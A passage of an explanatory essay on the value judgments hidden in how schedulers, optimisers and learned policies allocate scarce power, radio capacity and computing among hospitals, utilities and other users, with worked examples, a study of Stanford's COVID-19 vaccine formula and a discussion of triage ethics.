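# Hidden value judgments in the automated allocation of scarce power, bandwidth and computing among critical services

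## What happens when critical services need more than there is

Hospitals, water companies, mobile networks and ambulance services depend on electricity, radio capacity and computing power. There is usually enough of each, but shortages occur when a power station fails on a cold evening, a crowd overloads a phone mast, or a surge of work fills a data centre. Some users then have to go without, and a machine usually selects which ones by following instructions that people gave it months or years before.

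Such a machine is a scheduler, a system that decides which users get a limited capacity and when. It may use fixed rules, optimisation (a search for the arrangement that scores best on some measure) or a learned policy, a rule that a machine-learning model has extracted from data or from trial and error. Some of the uses it handles are safety-critical, meaning that an interruption can injure or kill people, either directly or through services that depend on them. Hospital ventilators are safety-critical, and so are water pumping stations, because hospitals and fire crews need the water.

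### Electricity

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. When users draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal level, which in Europe is 50 hertz (cycles per second). If it falls far enough, power stations disconnect to protect their own machinery, which deepens the shortage and can black out a whole country. Operators prevent this by load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some users to keep the rest of the system working.

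The fastest power cuts involve no human decision at the time. Relays, which are automatic switches in substations, measure the grid's frequency and open when it drops past a set point. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances Britain's grid, and its defence plan, *EU NCER* (2025), gives the thresholds. The frequency normally stays within 0.2 hertz of 50. At 48.8 hertz the relays begin to disconnect customers, starting with about 5 percent of national demand, and by 48 hertz at least half must be off. The steps can follow one another within seconds. A relay responds only to frequency, so it cannot distinguish a care home from a car park. The care home's protection depends on an engineer's earlier decision about which circuits would have relays and which would trip first.

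A response that takes seconds can be too slow, and cutting demand can be the wrong remedy. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all power. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* puts the start of load shedding at 12:33:19 and the disconnection of the lines to France and Morocco two seconds later. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, reported that the shedding could not stop the collapse because the problem was excessive voltage.

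Human operators intervene when there are minutes to act. MISO, which runs the grid across 15 American states, described one such case to Louisiana's regulator in *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025). At 4:00 in the afternoon on 25 May 2025, a study showed that losing one 500-kilovolt line could set off uncontrolled cascading blackouts. American reliability standards require operators to correct such a condition within 30 minutes. At 4:21 MISO ordered the utility Entergy to shed 500 megawatts around New Orleans, and at 4:30 it ordered another utility to shed 100 more. The emergency lasted until 8:00. Nobody warned the public, and Entergy's *A message to customers in South Louisiana* expressed regret that the company had too little notice to prepare the people it cut off.

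Operators can plan for shortages they foresee. NESO's *Order of action* for the winter of 2025/26 goes from buying extra power to cutting supply. Fast reductions can lower demand by up to 20 percent, and rotating cuts within the day by up to 40 percent. Beyond that the government has to invoke emergency powers, probably with about 48 hours' notice. Under the UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (2026), network companies then carry out rota disconnection, cutting off 18 blocks of customers in turn, nominally for three hours at a time. Sites on an official protected list stay connected. For cuts that start after midnight, NESO proposes a plan by 2 p.m., an emergency team at the energy ministry confirms it by 3 p.m., and the network companies receive their schedules by 5:30 p.m.

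### Radio and computing

A base station, the mast and electronics that serve one cell of a mobile network, has a fixed band of radio frequencies to share among all the phones in its area. It divides the band into small units called resource blocks and reallocates them many times a second. A city cell simulated in *RRM-GPT* (2026), a study of learned radio scheduling, has 106 blocks to allocate in each half-millisecond slot. For each slot, the scheduler chooses which users to serve, how many blocks each gets and how densely to encode their data. *CellTwin* (2026), a project that reproduces live 5G cells in software, separates the problem of signal quality, which concerns each phone individually, from the problem of allocating blocks, where giving a block to one phone makes it unavailable to the others.

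The devices in a crowded mobile cell may include a phone dialling the emergency number, a tablet in an ambulance sending a patient's heart trace ahead to the hospital, and several hundred phones showing football. Mobile standards let an operator give the emergency call higher priority when the phone requests a connection. A shortage usually makes pages load slowly or calls fail rather than cutting everyone off, and users cannot tell whether the signal was weak or the scheduler gave the capacity to someone else.

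A computing cluster is a set of servers that run many programs as one pool. Each program, or job, comes with a request for processor time and memory. When the machines are full, the scheduler has to make new jobs wait or pre-empt running ones, which means stopping them to make room. Ambulance dispatch, hospital records and water network monitoring can run in such pools, often on machines rented from a cloud company and alongside jobs that aren't urgent. Placing a job usually takes seconds or less, but moving work to another site takes minutes or longer, provided that site has room, and new servers take months to arrive.

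Power, bandwidth and computing also depend on one another. A dispatcher who has electricity but no network cannot reach a crew, and a perfect signal does not help the crew if the dispatch software has stopped. The British emergency code makes ambulance control centres, and data centres that are vital to essential services, eligible for protection from rota power cuts.

### Triage

Medicine has long made choices like these, and its word for them, triage, has spread to other fields. Triage means sorting patients, or other claimants, by a rule when there is not enough to serve them all at once. Winslow (1995), in *Triage*, traces the word to the French *trier*, to sort, and to the grading of farm products such as wool and coffee. Dominique-Jean Larrey, chief surgeon of Napoleon's army, is usually credited with founding the medical practice, although Winslow notes that no record shows Larrey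 using the term. Armies of the time left their wounded where they fell until the battle was over. Turner and Shah (2024), in *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)*, describe how Larrey collected them during the fighting in light horse-drawn wagons, which cut the delay from 24 to 36 hours to about one hour, and operated on the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank.

*Triage in Medicine, Part I* (Iserson and Moskop, 2007) traces how later surgeons kept sorting the wounded but changed the rule for whom to treat first. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson proposed deferring men with slight wounds and men whose wounds would probably kill them anyway. A surgical manual from the First World War went further and held that a soldier whom surgeons could save might have to wait if they could treat a dozen others in the time his operation would take. Some planners in the same war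 wanted to begin with the lightly wounded, because they could soon fight again. To return men to duty, American military doctors in North Africa in 1943 gave their scarce penicillin to soldiers with gonorrhoea ahead of soldiers with infected wounds. Civilian hospitals adopted triage too, and the first systematic account of it in their emergency departments appeared in 1964.

The comparison of triage with grids and networks has a limit. Iserson and Moskop reserve the word "triage" for cases in which a health worker assesses each patient and then applies an established plan, but nobody examines a street before a relay cuts it off. Setting the relays is closer to what they call triage planning, which is writing the rule beforehand. Winslow worries that rules borrowed from triage may let the aim of doing the most good overall crowd out fairness and loyalty to individuals.

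### Value judgments, and how they hide

Larrey, Wilson and the doctors in North Africa could have agreed on all the medical facts, such as who would die without treatment, how long each operation would take and who would be fit to fight in a week. They would still have treated the men in different orders, because they wanted different things. Measurement or calculation can settle a technical claim. But people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about a value judgment, which is a claim about what matters more or who ought to bear a loss.

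If five users in a town want 100 megawatts between them and only 70 are available, 30 megawatts must be cut. That is a technical claim anyone can check. Whether all five should lose a little or one should lose everything is a value judgment, which measurement can't settle. The two kinds of claim often appear in the same sentence. "The hospital has its own generator, so cut the hospital first" combines a fact about a generator with a judgment that it is fair to give up some of the hospital's margin of safety to keep other people connected.

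A value judgment is hidden when nobody chose it as a value, or when the people it affects cannot see it. Under the British code, some homes keep their power while the next street loses it, because they share a circuit with a protected site and the network company cannot isolate them. No official decided that those households deserved power more. Software defaults can also set priorities that nobody chose. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source program for managing clusters of computers, ranks jobs by a whole number, which is normally zero unless somebody sets it. If nobody sets it for the dispatch software or for a colleague's test run, the two rank equally.

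An algorithm's objective can also contain a hidden value judgment. Das (2022) argues in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* that the objectives of allocation algorithms come mostly from economics and computer science, which customarily measure total benefit. Public institutions that ration scarce goods often follow other principles, such as giving priority to those in greatest need. An engineer who chooses to maximise total benefit therefore takes a side in an old dispute about how to allocate scarce goods, perhaps without knowing the dispute exists.

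Deliberate value judgments can also go unnoticed when they closely follow a technical step. In 1962 a committee in Seattle had to choose which patients would receive kidney dialysis, then rare and expensive. According to Jonsen and Edwards in *Resource Allocation*, the committee first asked who was likely to benefit medically. Too many patients passed, so the members then weighed "social worth", and their choices favoured the popular over the unpopular and school graduates over the uneducated. Das cites the same episode to warn that algorithms that appear objective can still be biased.

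A hidden value judgment is not necessarily wrong. Any rule for sharing a scarce resource leaves out some values, including rules that doctors have debated openly. Moskop and Iserson, in *Triage in Medicine, Part II*, find that triage systems tend to serve life, health, efficiency and fairness, and tend to disregard patients' autonomy and the doctor's loyalty to the individual. But when the judgment is hidden, nobody can say whether they accept what it leaves out.

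### What learned systems decide today

In electricity, fixed rules and people still decide the cuts. Britain's relays trip at set frequencies, its rota follows a published order, and in Louisiana operators ordered the cuts. Machine learning is used earlier, to forecast demand and wind and solar output. These forecasts are only advisory, but they affect who loses power because the operator sizes the next day's cuts by the shortfall it expects. Similarly, in computing clusters, learned predictions of how long a job will run or how much memory it will need help a scheduler fit more jobs onto each machine. People generally assign the numbers that determine which jobs go first.

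Radio networks have gone furthest in using AI to allocate capacity. In May 2026 Ericsson (2026), the Swedish maker of network equipment, announced that it and the American operator T-Mobile had moved a neural-network scheduler into large-scale trials on live customer traffic. They measured downloads up to 15 percent faster than with the older rule-based methods. Fierce Network's *T-Mobile fetes AI RAN innovation with Ericsson* reports that the trials began in 2025 and spread to cities including Los Angeles and New York, with commercial use planned for the third quarter of 2026. Ericsson's June release, *The RAN Gets Smarter* (2026), announced that the software was on sale and reported more than 15 deployments and trials. By November Ericsson's chief technology officer estimated that about 60,000 network nodes ran AI of this general kind, according to IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G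 Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026).

The product is called a scheduler, but the learned part that the announcements focus on is link adaptation. AT&T (2026), which tested Ericsson's version, explains that link adaptation determines how much data to transmit at a given instant. That is mostly a technical question about a user the scheduler has already picked. The announcements do not make clear how much the neural network also influences which users get picked.

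A second group of products comes much closer to choosing between people. A network slice is a share of a mobile network with guaranteed performance, and operators usually configure slices by hand. In February 2026 Nokia (2026) and Amazon's cloud division presented AI agents that read network measurements along with weather, traffic and event listings, and adjust the slices themselves. The operators du and Orange were the first to try them. Nokia lists first responders and hospitals among the beneficiaries, along with gamers on premium plans and VIP spectators at concerts. In July Vodafone (2026) demonstrated a similar system in Albania that sets up slices automatically in emergencies or sudden surges. These are pilots and demonstrations, and neither Nokia nor Vodafone has published the order in which its agents would serve those groups if capacity ran out. RCR Wireless' *Ericsson AI in RAN*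 similarly complains that Ericsson says little about oversight of its own agents or how to undo what they have done.

Researchers are working on schedulers that learn the whole decision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey, covers agents that learn by trial and error to assign blocks to users. The designer decides how much speed, delay, fairness and reliability each count toward the reward the agents try to maximize. Other models learn by imitation. *RRM-GPT* was trained on about 6.5 million decisions by an existing scheduler in a simulator, and *CellTwin* infers a live network's fairness constraints from its past allocations. A model that learns this way adopts whatever compromises the older scheduler made between users, and an outsider could not find them by reading its code.

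## How a scheduler's settings decide who goes without

A scheduler that rations electricity by optimisation usually solves some version of one short problem. Each user, numbered i, wants a certain amount of power and loses some part of it, dᵢ. The scheduler searches for the set of losses that makes this sum as small as possible:

w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + … + wₙ × dₙ

The number wᵢ is the user's weight, which sets how much each megawatt that user loses counts in the sum. A megawatt lost by a hospital with weight 10 counts ten times as much as one lost by a street with weight 1. The whole sum is the objective, the quantity the scheduler tries to minimize (or, in other problems, maximize). Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023) set out the problem in this form in *Fairly Extreme* and note that grid operators routinely use variants of it to restore supply after damage and to carry out planned shutoffs.

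The search is limited to cuts that keep generation equal to the consumption of everyone still connected, take no more from any user than it wanted, and keep every line from overheating. Engineers can measure all of these limits. The same arithmetic works for radio or computing if d counts resource blocks or processor time. But many possible cuts usually satisfy the limits, and the choice among them depends on settings that cannot be measured from the grid.

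### One shortage under six rules

A hypothetical town, with invented figures, illustrates how much the settings matter. It has 70 megawatts to divide among five users. Demand is 10 megawatts at the hospital, 10 at the waterworks, 5 at the phone masts and emergency call centre combined, 50 in the homes and 25 at a data centre. A few of the homes have a resident who depends on electric breathing equipment. The scheduler must cut 30 megawatts, and the lines are strong enough for it to divide the cut in any way.

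| Rule (invented example; megawatts cut) | Hospital | Water | Phones and emergency calls | Homes | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total megawatts lost | any | any | any | any | any |
| Least cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Ranking, data centre last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Same ranking, data centre counted as critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Equal share for all | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
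| Equal share outside a protected list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The least-cost rule needs a price for each user's losses. Economists call this price the value of lost load, an estimate of what going without electricity costs users per megawatt-hour. Suppose it is $5,000 for homes, $10,000 for the data centre and $50,000 for the other three. Taking all 30 megawatts from homes then costs $150,000 an hour, while cutting off the data centre first costs $275,000, so the rule cuts power to homes.

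The two rankings sort users into priority tiers, and the scheduler serves each tier in full before any lower tier gets anything. They differ only in where they place the data centre. If an official moves it into the critical tier, perhaps because it hosts the ambulance dispatch software, 25 megawatts of cuts shift to the homes. The result is the same as under the least-cost rule, although the ranking doesn't take money into account. In the last row, the hospital, the waterworks and the phones are on the protected list, so homes and the data centre each lose 40 percent of what they wanted.

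Homes lose anywhere between 5 and 30 megawatts under rules that all sound reasonable, and every row rests on the same facts about power.

### Why leaving out the weights is not neutral

An engineer might argue that the weights cause the trouble and that it is more honest to leave them out. Some designers do consider having fewer coefficients an advantage. *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a controller that sheds load to restore falling voltage, and notes that the controller's formula needs no extra coefficients to balance voltage against lost load. An unweighted sum also has advantages for public policy, because no one has to rank a hospital ward against a street and there are no weights to lobby over.

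However, an unweighted sum is a weighted sum with every weight set to 1. A megawatt that runs water pumps then counts as much as a megawatt that runs an overnight computing job. In the town, the scheduler could black out the hospital, the waterworks, the phone masts and the emergency call centre, take 5 megawatts from the data centre, and get the same score as it would by taking 30 megawatts from homes. Because the rule weights megawatts equally, rather than people, a house with a heated pool also counts for more in the total than a house with one lamp and an oxygen machine.

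Since every cut of 30 megawatts scores the same, a simple program may break the tie by the order in which users appear in a file. On a real grid, the deciding factor is often the energy lost as heat in the wires. If a long line loses a tenth of the power sent down it, the generators have to produce about 1.11 megawatts to deliver 1 megawatt at the far end. Cutting 1 megawatt of demand in a village there frees 1.11 megawatts, while the same cut in a suburb beside the power station frees barely more than 1. A scheduler that looks for the smallest total cut will therefore cut the village first.

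*Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (Fang, Wang and Ding, 2024) shows how unevenly an optimiser can distribute power cuts. The study took a standard test network with 14 connection points, called buses, doubled the demand and removed the largest generator. That left 440 megawatts of capacity for 518 megawatts of demand, so at least 78 megawatts had to be cut. The optimiser minimised the cost of generation plus a penalty of $500,000 for each megawatt-hour of unserved demand, the same at every bus. It put all the cuts on three buses, and the other buses with customers lost nothing. Demand at bus 14 was 29.8 megawatts, and almost all of it was cut. Fang and colleagues attribute the pattern to line losses and the limits of the network. Requiring a very even spread increased the total cut by only 1.03 megawatts.

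This is a simulation of a small network, so it cannot show how often remote customers fare badly in practice. But it does show that when the objective doesn't account for location, a difference of about one megawatt in the total can decide which places lose power.

An operator can still defend equal weights as a policy. It may lack reliable information about whom each line serves, and badly chosen weights could do more harm than equal ones. But this defense rests on values and evidence, and the operator would have to justify the tie-breaker on the same grounds.

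### What the scheduler counts

Someone has to choose what d measures before anyone chooses a weight. Megawatts are the usual unit because the grid has to balance them, but a regulator may care more about the number of customers without power. If the town's homes count as thousands of customers, disconnecting just two other customers is enough to cover the shortage. One such pair is the data centre and the phone masts with the emergency call centre, counted together, which add up to exactly 30 megawatts. A rule that minimises the number of disconnected customers could therefore cut off the town's emergency line to keep the power on in every home.

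If a scheduler measures losses in money, the prices it uses push the cuts onto homes. Measuring losses in lives would require an estimate of how many people might die for each megawatt lost. A hospital with a good generator could then have lower priority than homes with breathing equipment, which the other units of measurement treat the same as neighbouring homes.

*Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018) compares ways of rotating power cuts among zones, with reference to Lesco, the company that supplies Lahore, Pakistan. One method gives each zone a one-hour outage in turn, so all zones spend about the same time without power. Another makes each zone give up about the same amount of power, so zones with low demand have outages more often than zones with high demand. Choosing between these methods means deciding whether to equalise outage time or the amount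 of power given up. The one-hour rota also cost 29 percent more, by the study's own measure of cost, than the lowest-cost schedule its optimiser found.

Even the choice between reporting losses in megawatts or as percentages can change who seems to have suffered most. In Fang and colleagues' network, bus 3 lost the most megawatts, but it was by far the largest consumer, and bus 14 lost a much larger share of its supply. If the concern is how much of normal life stops, ranking places by megawatts would put the wrong one at the top.

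### What the weights do

Researchers weight loads on quite different scales. Dolatyabi, Farajzadeh Bavil and Khodayar (2025), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration*, train software to reconnect customers after an outage and give each load a whole-number weight from 1 to 10. *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2024) gives each load a "criticality value" between 0 and 1 and requires that no load loses power while a less critical one stays on.

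Under the criticality scheme only the order of the values matters, so 0.9 and 0.1 lead to the same cuts as 0.51 and 0.49. In a weighted sum their ratio can matter too. Suppose a line is close to overheating, and cutting 1 megawatt at a hospital relieves it as much as cutting 3 megawatts at homes further away. If the hospital has weight 10 and the homes have weight 1, cutting the hospital adds 10 to the sum and cutting the homes adds 3, so the scheduler cuts the homes. If the hospital's weight is 2, the comparison is 2 against 3, and the scheduler cuts the hospital. The hospital outranks the homes in both cases, so an official who approved only the ranking would not have approved the choice of who loses power.

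With a weighted sum, a small change in one weight can also cause a large change in who loses power. In the town, the homes lose 30 megawatts as long as their price is below the data centre's $10,000. If a new survey raises the figure for homes from $9,900 to $10,100, the data centre loses all 25 of its megawatts and the homes lose 5. Two competent surveys might easily differ by more than that. Raising the hospital's price from $50,000 to $500,000 would change nothing, because the hospital was already safe. So the weights that attract the most public concern may matter least, while the important ones are close together in the middle of the list.

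The weight on total lost power also determines whether a scheduler will cut customers off to save money. Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, minimise generation cost plus a coefficient times the total load shed. They set the coefficient high enough that avoiding cuts always takes priority over saving on generation. With a small coefficient, the same program would leave customers without power when it was available but expensive.

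### Limits that no loss can outweigh

Some value judgments enter as constraints instead of weights. Zhou and colleagues cap the percentage of its load that each bus can lose, and they suggest lowering the cap for critical loads that cannot reduce their use. A protected list sets the cap at zero for the loads on it.

A ceiling works like an infinite weight. The loss of enough homes would outweigh a hospital with a weight of 50, but no number of homes would outweigh one with a ceiling of zero. This may be what people want for an intensive care unit, but the ceiling normally covers everything behind the same meter, so the hospital's offices and car park get the same absolute protection.

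Absolute protection can also fail when the shortage is large enough. The town's protected list leaves 75 megawatts that the scheduler can cut. If the shortage grows to 80, no permitted cut is large enough, and the program reports that the problem has no solution. Sundar and colleagues warn that this can happen when engineers choose ceilings on individual losses by rule of thumb. When there is no solution, someone has to break a limit quickly, and the list doesn't help them choose between the hospital and the waterworks because it treats both as untouchable.

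### Who shares a switch, and how large a shortage to plan for

A scheduler can only cut what its switches can separate. The controller in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* can either do nothing or shed 10 percent of the original load at each bus it controls. It cannot choose among the buildings that the bus feeds.

The size of the groups that must be switched off together can change who loses power, even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose the town's homes are on five circuits of 10 megawatts each, and every other user has a single switch. The ranking with the data centre last required cutting 25 megawatts from the data centre and 5 from homes. The smallest possible cut to homes is now 10, so the town loses 35 megawatts to cover a shortage of 30. A scheduler that minimises the total megawatts cut would reject this plan. It would still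 accept cutting the data centre, phone masts and call centre, or the hospital, waterworks and one circuit of homes, since each combination comes to exactly 30. Smaller circuits or remote-controlled meters would remove the problem, so who goes without power depends partly on investment decisions made years earlier.

The forecast matters when operators have to set the cuts ahead of time. Zhou and colleagues recommend assuming high demand, because a cut that is too small may fail to restore the balance. They propose planning for the average demand across the worst cases, such as the highest 5 percent of possible outcomes, and allow a different level of caution for each load.

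The case for caution is strong, since a collapse would hurt everyone, but planning for too large a shortage cuts off more power than necessary. If the town's operator plans for a shortage of 40 megawatts and only 30 turn out to be missing, the ranking with the data centre last takes 15 megawatts from homes where 5 would have been enough. The extra 10 megawatts all come from homes because the data centre has already been cut off, whereas under equal shares everyone would have given up part of them. The level of caution is therefore only partly a technical setting, because its effect on each user depends on the allocation rule that follows it.

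### Missing data and the Stanford vaccine list

A scheduler also needs a default value for users it has no data on. If nobody has told the network company about the breathing equipment in a house, the scheduler treats the house as an ordinary home. Hospitals had the same problem when they rationed the first COVID-19 vaccines, and one of them left an unusually clear record of how a formula can go wrong.

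In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a hospital system in California, had 5,000 COVID-19 vaccine doses for its first wave and used a formula to rank its staff. The formula gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, and those with higher scores went first, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* (2020). Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that employees got points for being 65 or older or 25 or younger, and also based on the state's vaccination guidelines and their job. The points for a job depended on how common COVID-19 was in that job and department, the percentage of tests that came back positive, and the job's share of the hospital's tests.

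Seven of Stanford's approximately 1,300 residents, doctors in training who were treating COVID-19 patients at the bedside, made the first vaccine list. Administrators and employees working from home were near the front of the line, according to *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020).

Several settings combined to leave most of Stanford's resident doctors out of its first COVID-19 vaccinations. Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) reported an email in which the residents blamed a blank field. Residents rotate between units, so they had no assigned "location", and the formula gave them zero points for it. That zero had the same effect as a zero for no exposure, although the residents had no location because they worked in so many places.

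Residents also missed out on points for age, because a typical resident's age falls between the two cutoffs, 25 and 65. Mary Leonard, who chaired the pediatrics department, wrote that the formula did place most residents within the first 10,000 doses. The leadership had not noticed that almost none would fall within the first 5,000. The same priority order was acceptable for a large delivery but indefensible for a small one.

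How the formula combined these factors also mattered. California's public health department had advised hospitals to consider risk factors "in sequence", starting with exposure at work and then age (CDPH, 2020). Under a sequence, age only separates people with similar exposure. Stanford instead added points together, so a senior doctor seeing patients by video could make up for low exposure with age. Its formula included the state's guidance as one item in the sum but didn't keep the order. According to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020), two of the job measures, prevalence and percentage positive, also seemed oddly similar. If they measured the same thing, including both roughly doubled its weight.

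These details reflected a disagreement about the goal. Ross and Brodwin explain that a rule for preventing deaths would favour older staff, while a rule for preventing infections would favour staff who met infected patients. Niraj Sehgal, Stanford's chief medical officer, made a similar point to The Stanford Daily when he said that different weights on similar variables would put different groups last. He also said that the lists were drafts for review that people had taken as final. Either goal is defensible, but the formula served even the goal of preventing deaths badly, because a 68-year-old who never enters a ward is at little risk of dying from an infection caught there.

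Stanford's managers first blamed the algorithm. It consisted of rules that people had written and used no machine learning. Health researcher Ziad Obermeyer told reporters that "no one should hide behind 'an error in the algorithm'". After residents protested on 18 December, Stanford dropped the algorithm and asked departments to name the people at highest risk. More than 600 residents and fellows received their first vaccine dose within days.

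Other hospitals had avoided the problem with cruder rules, in which mistakes are easier to spot. Karen Hao, who reported on the formula for MIT Technology Review, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that many hospitals she contacted looked only at a person's department. The University of California's hospital in San Francisco put everyone who worked in its COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, into one group.

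Rules also departed from their aims outside Stanford. *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* (Parker, Persad and Peek, 2022) argues that the federal committee that advised on American vaccine priorities broke its own stated principles when it turned them into a protocol. In one phase, for example, the committee used being 75 or older as the only sign of a high risk of death, although it had promised to reduce health inequities.

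### The reward that trains a learned scheduler

Stanford's formula was short enough to fit on one slide. A learned policy is harder to inspect, and the place to look for its designers' priorities is the reward used to train it.

Ebrahimi Dorcheh, Seyfi and Afghah (2025), in *DORA*, publish a reward short enough to read in full. Their scheduler divides the 106 resource blocks of a simulated 5G cell among three network slices. One slice serves two devices that need fast, reliable responses, the kind of service that remote-controlled machinery uses. Another serves two broadband users, and the last serves ten simple machines such as meters or sensors. Demand regularly exceeds the 106 blocks, by design, so the policy has to learn whom to disappoint. The reward is

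R = 0.5 × (fast-response score) + 0.4 × (broadband score) + 0.1 × (machine score)

and each score runs from 0, when all is well, down to −1.

The fast-response score compares the average delay with a target of 400 milliseconds. It is 0 at or below the target, falls to −1 at 800 milliseconds, and stays there however long the delay becomes. The broadband score does the same for average speed, with a target of 7 megabits per second and a score of −1 when nothing gets through. The machine score is the share of the ten machines that get a connection, minus 1. (As printed, the formulas for delay and speed have their signs the wrong way round and would punish the scheduler for beating its targets. This must be a misprint, since the trained scheduler does shorten delays and raise speeds.)

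The weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 apply to whole slices, which differ in size. Dividing each slice's weight among its members gives 0.25 to each fast-response device, 0.2 to each broadband user and 0.01 to each machine. If two more fast-response devices joined the cell, each one's weight would fall by half, even though their needs had not changed.

The reward also determines how the scheduler trades one service against another. Connecting one more machine adds 0.01, the same as cutting the average delay by 8 milliseconds when it is above the target or raising the average broadband speed by 0.175 megabits per second when it is below its target. The scheduler will therefore leave a sensor without any connection if the same blocks can raise two people's average download speed by slightly more than that amount. This seems sensible for a parking meter but may not be for a pressure sensor on a water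 main, and the reward has no term that could distinguish them.

Measuring delay by its average is another value judgment, because it can hide one device's long wait. If one of two fast-response devices waits 100 milliseconds and the other 700, the average is exactly 400, which the reward does not count as a failure. Within each slice, the scheduler assigns blocks to users in turn, which limits the inequality, but a user far from the mast still gets less data through each block than one close to it.

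Once the average delay reaches 800 milliseconds, the score is at its floor of −1. Letting the delay grow to 8 seconds lowers it no further, so the policy does better by assigning the blocks elsewhere. In effect it abandons a service that it cannot rescue, as the naval surgeon John Wilson proposed to do with hopelessly wounded men. Wilson's reason was medical, but *REAL* (2025), a similar slicing scheduler that keeps its scores within the same range, gives the numerical reason that very large penalties make training unstable and scores of similar size are easier to combine.

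Other designers rank the same three kinds of service in the same order as *DORA* but use different ratios, and in a crowded cell those ratios determine how many sensors lose service. In *RSLAQ* (2025) the network operator ranks the slices, and the ranks become weights of 0.40 for fast response, 0.33 for broadband and 0.27 for machines. Fast response counts about one and a half times as much as machines, compared with five times in *DORA*. *Task Specific Sharpness Aware O-RAN Resource Management using Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 2, 1 and 0.5, but these numbers set how sharply the reward reacts to each slice's quality, so they can't be compared directly with the other weights.

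Power grid rewards raise the same problem with higher stakes. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of practice problems for learning algorithms, includes a grid task with a single price for unserved power at every bus, so nothing in the reward leads a policy to treat a hospital's bus differently from any other. The reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) combines the cost of generation, a penalty for lost load and bonuses for keeping the grid stable. Its designers chose the constants mainly to give these parts the same order of magnitude. This is common advice for making training work, but it also sets a monetary value on blackouts for reasons unrelated to blackouts.

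Dolatyabi and colleagues do include priorities by giving each load a weight from 1 to 10. Their reward rises with each kilowatt restored, multiplied by that weight, and falls with line losses and violations of the grid's limits. The penalty on losses again puts remote customers at a slight disadvantage. The program places critical loads at random during training, which teaches the policy to cope with many layouts. Whoever installs the system then decides which real buildings deserve a weight of 10.

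The headline results, however, leave out the weights. On the larger of two test networks, the policy restored about 2,309 kilowatts, or 96 percent of the 2,400 that the local generators could supply. Customers on that network wanted 25,000 kilowatts, so more than nine-tenths of the demand would have stayed off under any policy. A good policy differs from a bad one in which customers it serves, but the result would still be 96 percent if all 2,309 kilowatts had gone to car parks.

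## The view that capacity should go where it does the most good

If an objective gives a car park the same weight as a hospital, one fix is to keep the optimiser and make it count the good that the power does. On this view, a scheduler that cannot serve everyone should save the most lives or, where no lives are at stake, prevent the most harm. Each user's weight would be the harm caused by losing one more megawatt there, and the scheduler would look for the cuts that do the least total harm.

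The case for this view is strong. Suppose a hospital keeps getting pairs of patients who need the same ventilator and will die without it. One patient in each pair has an 80 percent chance of surviving on the machine and the other has a 20 percent chance. Over a hundred such choices, about 60 more people die if the hospital always picks the second patient instead of the first. Anyone who prefers a rule other than saving the most lives has to justify the additional deaths. That rule also ignores wealth and rank. And it gives the best odds to people who don't know which patient they will be, although this argument is weaker for those who already know that a long-term illness would give them low priority.

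Medicine has developed this view furthest, because during the COVID-19 pandemic hospitals had to write down how they would ration ventilators before supplies ran out. American states call such plans crisis standards of care.

### Four values that pull apart

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues proposed an influential framework in 2020. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a guide for neurosurgeons, lists its four values: maximise benefits, treat people equally, promote and reward instrumental value, and give priority to the worst off. Instrumental value means usefulness in saving others, so it favours nurses and doctors. The guide points out that "benefits" could mean lives or years of life. *Model for ethical triaging of electroconvulsive therapy patients during the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that the "worst off" could also mean either the sickest patients or the youngest,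 who would have had the shortest lives if they died.

Rhodes, in *Pandemic Justice*, objected that the values contradict one another. Maximising benefit without regard to who receives it conflicts with putting the worst off first, because the sickest patient is often the least likely to benefit. Rhodes also found two incompatible reasons for favouring health workers. Treating them so that they can go back to saving others fits the aim of avoiding deaths, but rewarding their past service breaks medicine's rule against judging what patients deserve.

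Rhodes would replace maximisation with a narrow form of triage, in which doctors withhold the scarce resource from the few patients least likely to survive and treat everyone else by urgency. They would not rank everybody by expected benefit, since a patient with eleven months to live is hardly less deserving than one with twelve. During the American flu vaccine shortage of 2004, health departments gave priority to health workers and to the people most likely to die of flu, including the elderly. Rhodes points out that a planner maximising years of life would have begun with the young and healthy.

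The vaccine example is an argument against counting years of life, but not against counting lives, because a planner who wanted the fewest deaths would also have protected the elderly. The charge of contradiction is also weaker than it looks, because a rule can consistently give some points for likely benefit and some for disadvantage, just as a weighted sum can count both a hospital and a street. But the four values don't determine how many points each should get, so whoever assigns the points decides which value takes priority.

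### From principle to points

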